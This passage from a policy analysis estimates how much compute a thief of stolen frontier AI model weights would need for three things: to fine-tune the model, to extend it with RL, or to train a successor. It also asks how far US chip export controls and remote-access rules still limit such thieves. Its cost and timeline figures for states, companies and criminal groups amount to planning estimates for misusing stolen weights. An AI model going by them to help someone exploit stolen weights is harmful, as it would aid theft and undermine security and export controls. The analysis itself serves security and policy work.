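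The objection is therefore mostly right, but the successor can get the new information without a better teacher. It can use more pre-training, tests that show which answers are correct, or a long search for solutions that the old model could not find quickly. All of these take compute, which a thief with restricted chips lacks.

### Repeating the climb

If search can improve a model, the thief could train a new model on the results, search again with the new model, and repeat the process. This is called iterated distillation and amplification. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind used to master the board game Go in 2017 and which Ord describes in an account published by Forethought.

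The program starts with a network that estimates, for a given Go position, which moves a skilled player would choose and who will win. The program improves on these estimates by searching through thousands of possible continuations, using the estimates to decide which ones to explore. The search finds better moves than the network alone but takes far more compute. The program plays 25,000 games against itself this way, then trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winners of the games. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

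After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat world champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, with a rating of 5,185 when using search. The older AlphaGo was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The network had learned a great deal from search, but most of AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength still depended on extra compute during play.

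AlphaGo Zero surpassed its own earlier versions because the rules of Go determined the winner of every finished game, which provided new information about whether the program's judgements had been right. Programs can also check some answers in mathematics and programming, but many other tasks have no such check. Ord thinks the same process might work for language models, though he warns that it could level off quickly, need ever larger models, or take years of engineering.

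Language models have since shown parts of this pattern. Each RL step is a small version of the same cycle, with many attempts at each task in place of the search. Khatri and colleagues' performance curves rose and then levelled off, as AlphaGo Zero's did, though at a much less impressive level. DeepSeek has also repeated a larger cycle several times, training specialist models with RL and distilling their skills into a general model. But its later models also had new data and architectures, so it is unclear how much of their progress came from repeating the cycle.

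Repeated distillation without a search or a grader does not seem to work. Bao and colleagues used a small RL-trained model to teach a medium-sized one, which then taught a larger one. In every chain, the large model scored lower than when it learned directly from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were better at the problems. No developer appears to have published results showing a language model improving across many fields as long and steadily as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

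The thief would also complete each round much more slowly than AlphaGo Zero, which completed more than 1,000 rounds of 25,000 games each in 40 days. A language-model loop that includes a new base model requires a pre-training run every round. In the worked example, one round takes almost six months on 10,000 H100s and almost five years on 1,000.

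## Research compute and the stolen model as a researcher

The estimate of 42 million H100-hours for a successor assumes that the thief already knows how to train it. Developers usually don't know this at the start, so they run many smaller experiments to choose a design, test data and find bugs. This research tends to use several times as much compute as the final run.

### How much compute goes to research

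Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated the split for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the companies' filings before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared one year of each company's spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models released in a 12-month period starting one quarter later. They used the later period because companies pay for a model's research months before its release.

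Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024.

These shares are uncertain because the companies do not disclose everything needed to calculate them. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, rental price and, where necessary, training FLOP. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is probably too low, since the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because the company disclosed only what it paid others for compute, not the cost of its own machines.

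The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips are often idle during research, while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next job, so final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. For a thief with few chips, the share of spending is the better guide, because an idle chip is still unavailable for anything else.

The table applies each share to two of the earlier examples, the RL run on 5 trillion tokens and the successor built with the stolen model's help.

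| Final run as a share of the total | RL run, total H100-hours | Successor, total H100-hours | Successor, time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no research) | 11 million | 42 million | Just under 6 months |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 49 million | 190 million | 2 years |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 89 million | 340 million | Almost 4 years |
| 9.6% (OpenAI, 2024) | 115 million | 440 million | 5 years |

The lower rows probably overstate what a single project needs, because the companies' spending also paid for long-term research and models they never released. A thief with one goal could skip much of that.

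### Which experiments a thief can skip

A company that trails the frontier should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that it can learn from publications and rumours, train on the outputs of leading models, or study how those models behave. Even knowing that something is possible helps it choose what to try.

If so, followers should use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and it also accounted for most of the exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation of distillation. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the difference between OpenAI and MiniMax is large. For every hour of final training, OpenAI paid for about 9.4 hours of other work and MiniMax for about 3.4, or 64 percent less.

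A thief who only extends the stolen model can skip nearly all the experiments behind its pre-training. The victim has already chosen the number of layers and experts and the mixture of data, and the weights contain the results of those choices. The thief also knows that the architecture works at full size, which takes more compute to test than anything else.

The RL experiments are harder to avoid, because the thief has to find settings that suit its own chips, software and tasks. Denain and Wu also count generating synthetic data as research compute, and the thief cannot skip this step if it lacks the victim's data.

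A successor needs more experiments than an extension does. The stolen file does not include the learning rates the victim used, and settings that worked for 100 billion active parameters may fail for 200 billion. Even if the thief could skip half of the research that OpenAI's ratio implies, the successor would take about 240 million H100-hours, or nearly three years on 10,000 chips.

### Frontier models under 10²⁶ FLOP

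Final runs at the frontier may be smaller than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most Claude models released in 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these include models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure covers RL as well as pre-training.

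A state with a large but not exceptional supply of chips could manage a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35 percent utilisation, an H100 performs 0.35 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. 50,000 of them perform 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run would take 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. That is 80 million H100-hours, which would cost $120 million to $240 million at the rental prices used earlier.

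The 67-day estimate is optimistic because it assumes 35 percent utilisation, the top of Denain and Wu's range for pre-training, and RL uses chips less efficiently. If a quarter of the FLOP went to RL at 10 percent utilisation and the rest to pre-training at 28 percent, the same run would take four months. Either way, the state would have enough chips for one such run, but it might lack the methods that make 10²⁶ FLOP sufficient for a frontier model.

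机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms might let a developer stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Someone who steals a model's weights learns little about the algorithms that produced them.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, guesses that the methods Anthropic began using in 2026 make pre-training about three times as compute-efficient. A state with 50,000 H100s but without those methods would then need 200 days for the pre-training that Anthropic could do in 67. Nesov also notes that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the largest, such as Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

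Frontier development can take many chips even when the final training run is small. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost at most 2.4 percent of that, although a large part of the spending must have gone to serving customers. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research compute to final-run compute, such a run and the research behind it would take about 840 million H100-hours, or almost two years on 50,000 chips. The state would therefore have enough chips to copy a known method, but might have too few to discover that method quickly on its own.

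### Research done by the stolen model

A stolen model could help the thief discover those methods. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an unreleased GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's AI research five times as fast. He argues that a lagging country that stole the model could also speed up its research fivefold and might overtake the leader.

The best evidence on the size of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure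 were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One explanation for the drop is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

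METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A thief who has only the weights would also lack that information.

Some of METR's findings suggest that the thief would gain less from the model than Anthropic has. Anthropic's models cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so the thief would need its own skilled researchers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that finding applies to a company with Anthropic's chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating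 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown how much the speed-up depends on compute.

A stolen research model would also go out of date quickly. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 175.8 on AECI in August 2026 and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released to the public by November, scored 179.4. Someone who stole the August model would, three months later, have had a weaker researcher than any customer could rent. The thief might still prefer the stolen copy, since Anthropic could not monitor its use or cut off access.

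### Why experiments limit the speed-up

Testing new training ideas requires chips. Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much this requirement matters. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. Suppose both used to contribute equally, each adding one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one unit but total progress doubles from two units to four, methods must supply three units, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

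She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better methods:

Speed of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Making research two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

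The same formula applies to a thief. Suppose the stolen model multiplies researchers' labour by ten for both the thief and the victim, and the two teams are otherwise equally good. Suppose also that the thief has a seventh of the victim's experiment compute, which is about the largest gap that Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects between Chinese firms and the United States under looser controls. Before the theft, when only the victim has the model, the thief's research would go at √(1/70), or 12 percent, of the victim's speed. Afterwards it would go at √(1/7), or 38 percent.

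The theft would make the thief's research about 3.2 times as fast, but the victim would still find improvements more than twice as quickly as the thief. If the thief had a hundredth of the victim's experiment compute, its research speed would rise from 3 to 10 percent of the victim's. If the thief already had an open model that had tripled its labour, replacing it with the stolen one would make its research only 1.8 times as fast.

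The answer also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments accounted for three-quarters of the exponent instead of half, ten times as much labour would make research only 1.8 times as fast, even for a thief who had no better model before the theft.

### Better ideas can save chips

Good researchers get more from each experiment. They can find a bug by reading the code before a run starts, or stop a run early when its loss levels off too soon. A thief could have the stolen model do this work without running many large experiments.

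Better engineering may be the quickest way to save compute. Workshop Labs and the *SLAI T-Rex* team both made savings by rewriting their software. If a thief raised utilisation from Prime Intellect's 3.6 percent to 10 percent, an RL run on 5 trillion tokens would take 11 million H100-hours instead of 31 million. Tests of faster code can often be short, so labour matters more here than Cotra's formula implies.

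These savings are limited because a thief cannot keep tripling utilisation. The thief can also rediscover ideas that others have found or published, which should be easier than discovering new ones. But matching the victim's next release might require ideas that nobody outside the victim's company has had.

Small experiments can also lead to the wrong conclusion. A thief who tested Khatri and colleagues' finished recipe only on the 8-billion-parameter model might have dropped the precision fix, which the larger Scout model needed. Other problems appear only after days of large-scale training, however clever the researcher is.

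### Dividing the chips

The stolen model needs chips to do research, so its research agents compete with the RL rollouts for the same hardware.

A thief with 10,000 H100s for six months has 44 million H100-hours. At 3 percent utilisation, one H100 running the invented model generates about 530,000 tokens an hour, or nearly 150 a second. If a research agent writes 50 tokens a second, each chip can support about three agents. The true number would be lower because agents also use compute to read code and results.

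Under Cotra's formula, if agents supply all the labour, the thief should divide its research chips equally between running the agents and their experiments. The table shows what that leaves for RL. The second-to-last column gives the efficiency gain the research must produce for the smaller RL run to match one that used every chip. The last column gives the utilisation needed if that gain came entirely from faster software.

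| Chips for research | Agents running | Rollout tokens for RL at 10% utilisation | Improvement needed to break even | RL utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 trillion | – | 10% |
| 25% | 3,700 | 15 trillion | 1.3 times | 13% |
| 50% | 7,400 | 10 trillion | 2 times | 20% |
| 75% | 11,100 | 5 trillion | 4 times | 40% |

Spending a quarter of the chips on research looks worthwhile, because a capable team should be able to raise utilisation from 10 to 13 percent. Spending half would pay off only if utilisation reached the top of Denain and Wu's range for RL or the training method improved. Spending three-quarters would pay off only if the research produced a substantially better method, since 40 percent utilisation is unrealistic for RL.

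The case for research is stronger than the table shows, for two reasons. First, the first few trillion tokens of an RL run usually add more than the last few, so a thief who gives up a quarter of the tokens loses less than a quarter of the possible gain. In Khatri and colleagues' largest run, the second half of the compute added only about 5 percent of the total gain. Second, some discoveries, such as the precision fix in that study, raise the ceiling on performance, which extra rollouts cannot do.

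However, thousands of agents are worth less than thousands of good researchers. Cotra notes that a team of ten does less than ten times as much valuable work as one person, and many agents might try similar ideas or wait for the same experiments. The thief's human staff would also have to check the results. A few hundred agents might achieve most of what several thousand could, leaving more chips for experiments and RL.

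A thief with 1,000 H100s has less compute for either. Giving a quarter of its chips to research would support about 370 agents and provide 550,000 H100-hours for their experiments over six months. Khatri and colleagues' study used the equivalent of about a million H100-hours. The other 750 chips could train on about 1.5 trillion tokens of rollouts at 10 percent utilisation. Such a thief would do best to rely on published methods and use the agents mainly to write faster software and build RL tasks.

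## What chip export controls still deny after a theft

The supply of chips available to a thief in China depends largely on American export controls, which changed twice in 2026. In January, the United States loosened its limits on selling chips to China. In November, it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The requirement also covers companies elsewhere whose parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

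Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), which draws on records released by a House committee, reports that by May companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Nvidia could sell 75,000 each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD.

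Chips approved for export may not be delivered. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes the head of BIS telling Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal". Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200, in a single quarter. That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

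Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that export rules did not cover cloud computing. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

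The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. BIS reviews each application individually and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres that already provide more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

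The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had to suspend shipments to the four Asian countries.

The same rule removed an export classification for model weights, which BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced. Removing it hardly affects theft, because a thief would not apply for a licence. The government can still restrict how developers share their models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

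### The remote-access threshold in RL runs

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports this figure by equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 300 of the newer GB200s.

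760 H100s running for a year provide 6.7 million H100-hours. At 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and 10 percent utilisation, that is enough for RL on about 3 trillion tokens of rollouts with the invented model. The table compares the threshold with training runs from earlier sections, treating the H800 as equal to the H100.

| Training | H100-hours | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's RL and example data | 147,000 | 8 days |
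| DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | 2.7 million | 5 months |
| RL on 5 trillion tokens with the invented model | 11 million | 20 months |
| Cursor's own training for Composer 2 (lower estimate) | 18 million | 2.7 years |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 percent utilisation | 80 million | 12 years |

A customer just below the threshold could repeat R1's training about 45 times a year, but could not finish the 5-trillion-token run before several new models had come out. The threshold would obstruct RL at 2026 scale, though it would have done little to stop DeepSeek in January 2025.

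Running a stolen model is much easier. At the earlier estimate of three agents per chip, 760 H100s could run about 2,300 agents. BIS wrote that it wants to deny computing power for both training and running advanced models, but at this threshold the rule restricts training much more than running.

TPP also measures arithmetic but not memory speed, which usually limits how fast a chip can generate rollouts. Twelve million TPP would equal about 5,100 H20s. If each generated math rollouts 95 percent as fast as an H800, as Yan and colleagues' results imply, they would match about 4,800 H800s at this task. TPP is therefore a better measure of a chip's value for updating weights than for generating rollouts, which takes most of the chips in an RL run. The rule's treatment of linked data centres suits RL better, because the chips generating rollouts do not have to be in the same building.

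### The argument that theft defeats the controls

The case against relying on chip controls after a theft has three premises:

1. Chip controls hold rivals back mainly by denying them large pre-training runs.
2. Stolen weights supply the result of such a run.
3. The remaining training takes so few chips that the controls cannot prevent it.

If all three are true, the controls deny a thief very little. No prominent author seems to defend the whole argument, but several support parts of it. Banerjee argues that a lagging country could overtake the leader by stealing a model that speeds up AI research. In January 2025, Amodei described RL as cheap enough for several companies to make good reasoning models from a strong base model, although he expected that to change. Anthropic writes that distillation lets Chinese developers weaken the effect of export controls and get near-frontier capability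 at a fraction of the cost. Stolen weights would give them a more complete copy than distillation does.

The best-known critics of the controls argue instead that tightening them would push China to become self-reliant sooner. Rhodium Group names Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, among those who make this argument, which could be true whether or not anyone steals a model.

The reply to the argument from theft is that the remaining training is now expensive, and the thief must repeat it for each generation. A thief who matches one release must soon match the next, and the stolen weights no longer help if the victim has moved to a better base model. Amodei predicted the rise in RL spending. Anthropic adds that finding better algorithms takes compute, and that even distillation requires a minimum number of chips. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer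 has published its weights, if governments apply the controls at the right points. The same reasoning applies to theft, because a thief, like someone who downloads an open model, has the weights but still needs chips.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on Chinese competitors, as Nvidia would from looser ones. Their arguments therefore need checking against the costs.

### Testing the premises

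The first premise was more plausible when pre-training took nearly all of a model's compute. Controls limit the number of chips a country has, whatever it uses them for. A state with 50,000 H100s could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 67 days, so a limit of that size would not prevent a large pre-training run. But the state would have trouble doing that run while also running experiments and RL and serving millions of users. Running a million agents on the hypothetical model would take about 330,000 H100s, even though the theft had saved all the compute needed to train it.

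The second premise holds for the stolen model, but the benefit fades once the victim moves to a better base model. If the thief then has to build a successor, the stolen model saves only about 40 percent of the chip time in the worked example.

In another respect, the premise understates what theft supplies, because the weights also contain the benefits of training methods that the thief does not know. If Nesov is right that Anthropic's 2026 methods make pre-training three times as efficient, stealing a base model that took Anthropic 10²⁶ FLOP to train would save a thief with older methods the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP needed to reproduce it.

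Whether the third premise holds depends on how much the thief wants to improve the stolen model. Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes less than a hundred H100-hours, and Prime Intellect's extension of a much smaller model probably took less than a million. If RL takes one to three times as many chip-hours as pre-training, matching a full new release of the hypothetical model would take 12 million to 36 million H100-hours.

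Even 36 million GPU-hours, not counting research, would take only 30 days on 50,000 H100s, but four years on 1,000. The work that remains after a theft is therefore manageable for a state with many chips but impractical for a small company, so stolen weights are most useful for extending a model when the thief already has a lot of compute.

The reply is also weak because the thief needs new training compute for each generation only if it cannot steal again. A thief who copied every release could stay close behind the victim without training anything. The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times cited make repeated theft a realistic concern. The victim might improve its security after the first theft, but only if it noticed the theft.

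Chip export controls won't stop a thief from using or lightly modifying a stolen model. They can still limit the thief's ability to keep up without stealing again, because that takes many chips.

### When running costs dominate

The argument from theft covers only the compute needed for training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a future in which training compute levels off at about GPT-5's level while developers use 100 times as much compute to run their models. A thief would avoid the training but still need all the compute to run the model, so stealing the weights would become much less attractive.

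Suppose training a model takes 12 million H100-hours and running it at scale for its useful life takes another 12 million. Stealing the weights saves the thief half of the total. If running the model takes a hundred times as much compute, the theft saves only 12 million of 1,212 million hours, or 1 percent. Chip controls would then limit nearly everything the thief wanted to do at scale.

Ord makes an exception for thieves who need high performance on only a few tasks. At the generation speed assumed earlier, a task that takes a million tokens needs about two H100-hours, which cost $3 to $6. Extra running time can also make up for a weaker model, so more models might become dangerous if used by someone with a narrow aim. Ord also expects chip controls to become less effective in this future, because running a model does not require a single large data centre.

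His assumption about training has only partly held up. Kaplan's figure for most Claude models of 2026 suggests that Anthropic's training compute did not grow much. But the models kept improving through better algorithms, so their weights became more valuable to steal.

When a model reasons at length for a user, it has to use that much compute again for the next question. Compute-intensive RL during training also consists largely of running the model, but the developer does it once and the result stays in the weights. If RL takes as many chip-hours as pre-training, a stolen copy of the finished hypothetical model contains the results of 24 million H100-hours instead of 12 million.

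More spending on RL therefore makes the weights more valuable on the day of the theft, but also makes it more expensive for the thief to keep up afterwards. Ord treats compute spent on RL separately and considers its consequences less clear. The two cases overlap when RL teaches a model to give longer answers.

### How large the compute gap could become

Rhodium Group modelled how two American policies would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. Under one, which lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

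In the second scenario, the government enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. This doubles the 2027 gap from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030, the gap is 17-fold if Chinese chip production expands slowly and 5-fold if it expands quickly. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely.

Enforcement has been uneven. Anthropic cites a criminal case against three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips. Rhodium reports that the Commerce Department restricted the Singapore firm Megaspeed on 23 November, after reports that officials had delayed action against it for months. If smuggling continues, the compute gap will be smaller than it would be if the rules were fully enforced.

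The gap between individual sites is similar. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has the capacity of a million H100s, as Cursor says, Horinger has the capacity of about 70,000.

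Epoch AI noted that China has abundant energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips are less energy-efficient. An analysis cited by Anthropic projected that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Neither figure measures how much compute China could devote to one project.

### Turning the gap into months

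A developer with less compute can reach the same capability later, once better methods have reduced the compute needed. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the leader has g times as much compute as the follower, the time needed for efficiency to make up the difference is:

Lag in months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(6)

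At a gap of 6 times, the lag is exactly a year.

| Compute gap | Where it comes from | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Looser controls, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 7 months |
| 6 times | 2027, before stricter enforcement | 12 months |
| 7 times | Looser controls, 2027 | 13 months |
| 12 times | Stricter enforcement, 2027 | 17 months |
| 14 times | Horinger compared with Colossus 2 | 18 months |
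| 17 times | Stricter enforcement, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 19 months |

Doubling the gap from 6 to 12 times adds less than five months, because each extra month of progress reduces the required compute by the same factor. The results for 2027 fall within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure with tighter controls.

The calculation makes several strong assumptions, including that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does. If methods took six months to spread, the lags for 7-fold and 12-fold gaps would be 19 and 23 months. The calculation also assumes that both sides devote the same share of their compute to their best model. A state that doubled its share could reduce an effective gap from 7-fold to 3.5-fold, and the lag to about 8 months.

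The formula also keeps the follower's compute fixed while efficiency improves. If both sides' compute grew fourfold a year, a rate Epoch AI has used for frontier training, the lags would fall to 7 and 9 months. The formula also assumes a single rate of improvement, but the rate may differ between pre-training, RL and different kinds of task. The Anthropic and OpenAI evidence suggests that progress sped up in 2026, which would shorten the lag in months without narrowing the capability gap.

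These lags apply to a follower that trains its own models. A theft removes the lag at once, giving the thief about 13 months of progress if the gap is sevenfold and 17 months if it is twelvefold. Stricter controls increase the value of a single theft, because the thief would have taken longer to match the stolen model alone. They also slow the thief's progress afterwards, so the lag gradually returns unless the thief steals again.

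### Three thieves

A stolen model can be considered current until the victim releases a better one, or until an equally good model would have been available without the theft. Recent releases suggest that the first period lasts three to seven months. OpenAI took seven months to get from o1-preview to o3, and by November 2026 the public Fable 5.2 was better than Anthropic's best internal model from August.

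The table applies the earlier cost estimates to three thieves. It leaves out research and assumes that each thief uses all its chips for the job.

| | State with 50,000 H100s | Company with 4,000 H100s | Criminal group with 48 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours in six months | 220 million | 18 million | 210,000 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | Seconds of arithmetic | Under a minute of arithmetic | 50 minutes |
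| RL on 5 trillion tokens | 9 days | Just under 4 months | 27 years |
| Successor, with the stolen model's help | 5 weeks | 14 months | 100 years |

#### A state with tens of thousands of chips

Fifty thousand H100s is fewer than the 75,000 chips BIS approved Nvidia to sell to Alibaba alone. It is also about 3.5 percent of the 1.44 million AI chips that SpaceXAI was close to having in operation, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026).

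This state could achieve all three ambitions. With research compute at MiniMax's or OpenAI's ratio, the RL run would take six weeks to three months, so the state could plausibly extend the model before the victim's next release. A successor would take five months to a year. If the state used half its chips to run the stolen model for its own agencies and companies, the RL run and the successor would each take twice as long.

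Without further training, the stolen model would stay level with the victim's best for three to seven months. In fields with good training tasks, further training might keep it competitive for one more release, as Cursor managed on Terminal-Bench. It would then have stayed competitive for about a year in total. This is less likely if the victim moves to a much better base model. Going by the gaps Rhodium reports, the country's developers would need 13 to 17 months to train an equally good model themselves.

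Export controls affect this thief's plans the most. With 500,000 H100s instead of 50,000, the successor and its research would take two and a half to five weeks of chip time, though no research programme could move that fast. With 5,000, they would take at least four years.

#### A company with a few thousand chips

BIS approved 4,000 Nvidia chips for BYD. A Chinese company that rented that many H100s from a data centre abroad would be using more than five times the remote-access threshold, so the chips would now require a licence.

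This company could easily modify the model and could extend it in one field. RL on a trillion tokens would take about three weeks, or three and a half months including research at MiniMax's ratio. The 5-trillion-token run would take 17 months including research, which is too long to match the victim's next release in every field. A successor would take more than five years at the same ratio.

The model's general abilities would stay current for three to seven months. RL might keep it competitive in the chosen field for one more release if the company started immediately and already had suitable tasks and training code. Free models could also catch up with it, as they did after the LLaMA and Miqu leaks.

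The company would also need chips to serve customers. If it used half its chips for this, it could run 6,000 agents at three per H100, but every training run would take twice as long. Export controls therefore limit both how far the company can improve the stolen model and how much it can earn from it.

#### A criminal group with dozens of chips

Forty-eight H100s fill six ordinary servers, each of which could hold one copy of the hypothetical model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. These chips amount to 6 percent of the remote-access threshold. The rule targets much larger users and hardly affects whether a group like this can use a stolen model.

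The group could modify the model but could not train a successor. Fine-tuning an adapter would take about an hour, plus time for setup and failed attempts. A small extension, using RL with LoRA on 10 billion tokens, would take about two weeks at 10 percent utilisation and might improve one narrow skill. The same training on 100 billion tokens, still only a fiftieth of the example run, would take almost five months.

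The victim would probably release a better model within three to seven months, and the group could do little to keep up. But that may matter little if the group only wants the model for a few tasks. Ord's exception applies here, since the group can let the model work longer on each task instead of training it further. Chip controls could prevent this only if they covered individual servers, so the main protection against such a group is keeping the weights secure.
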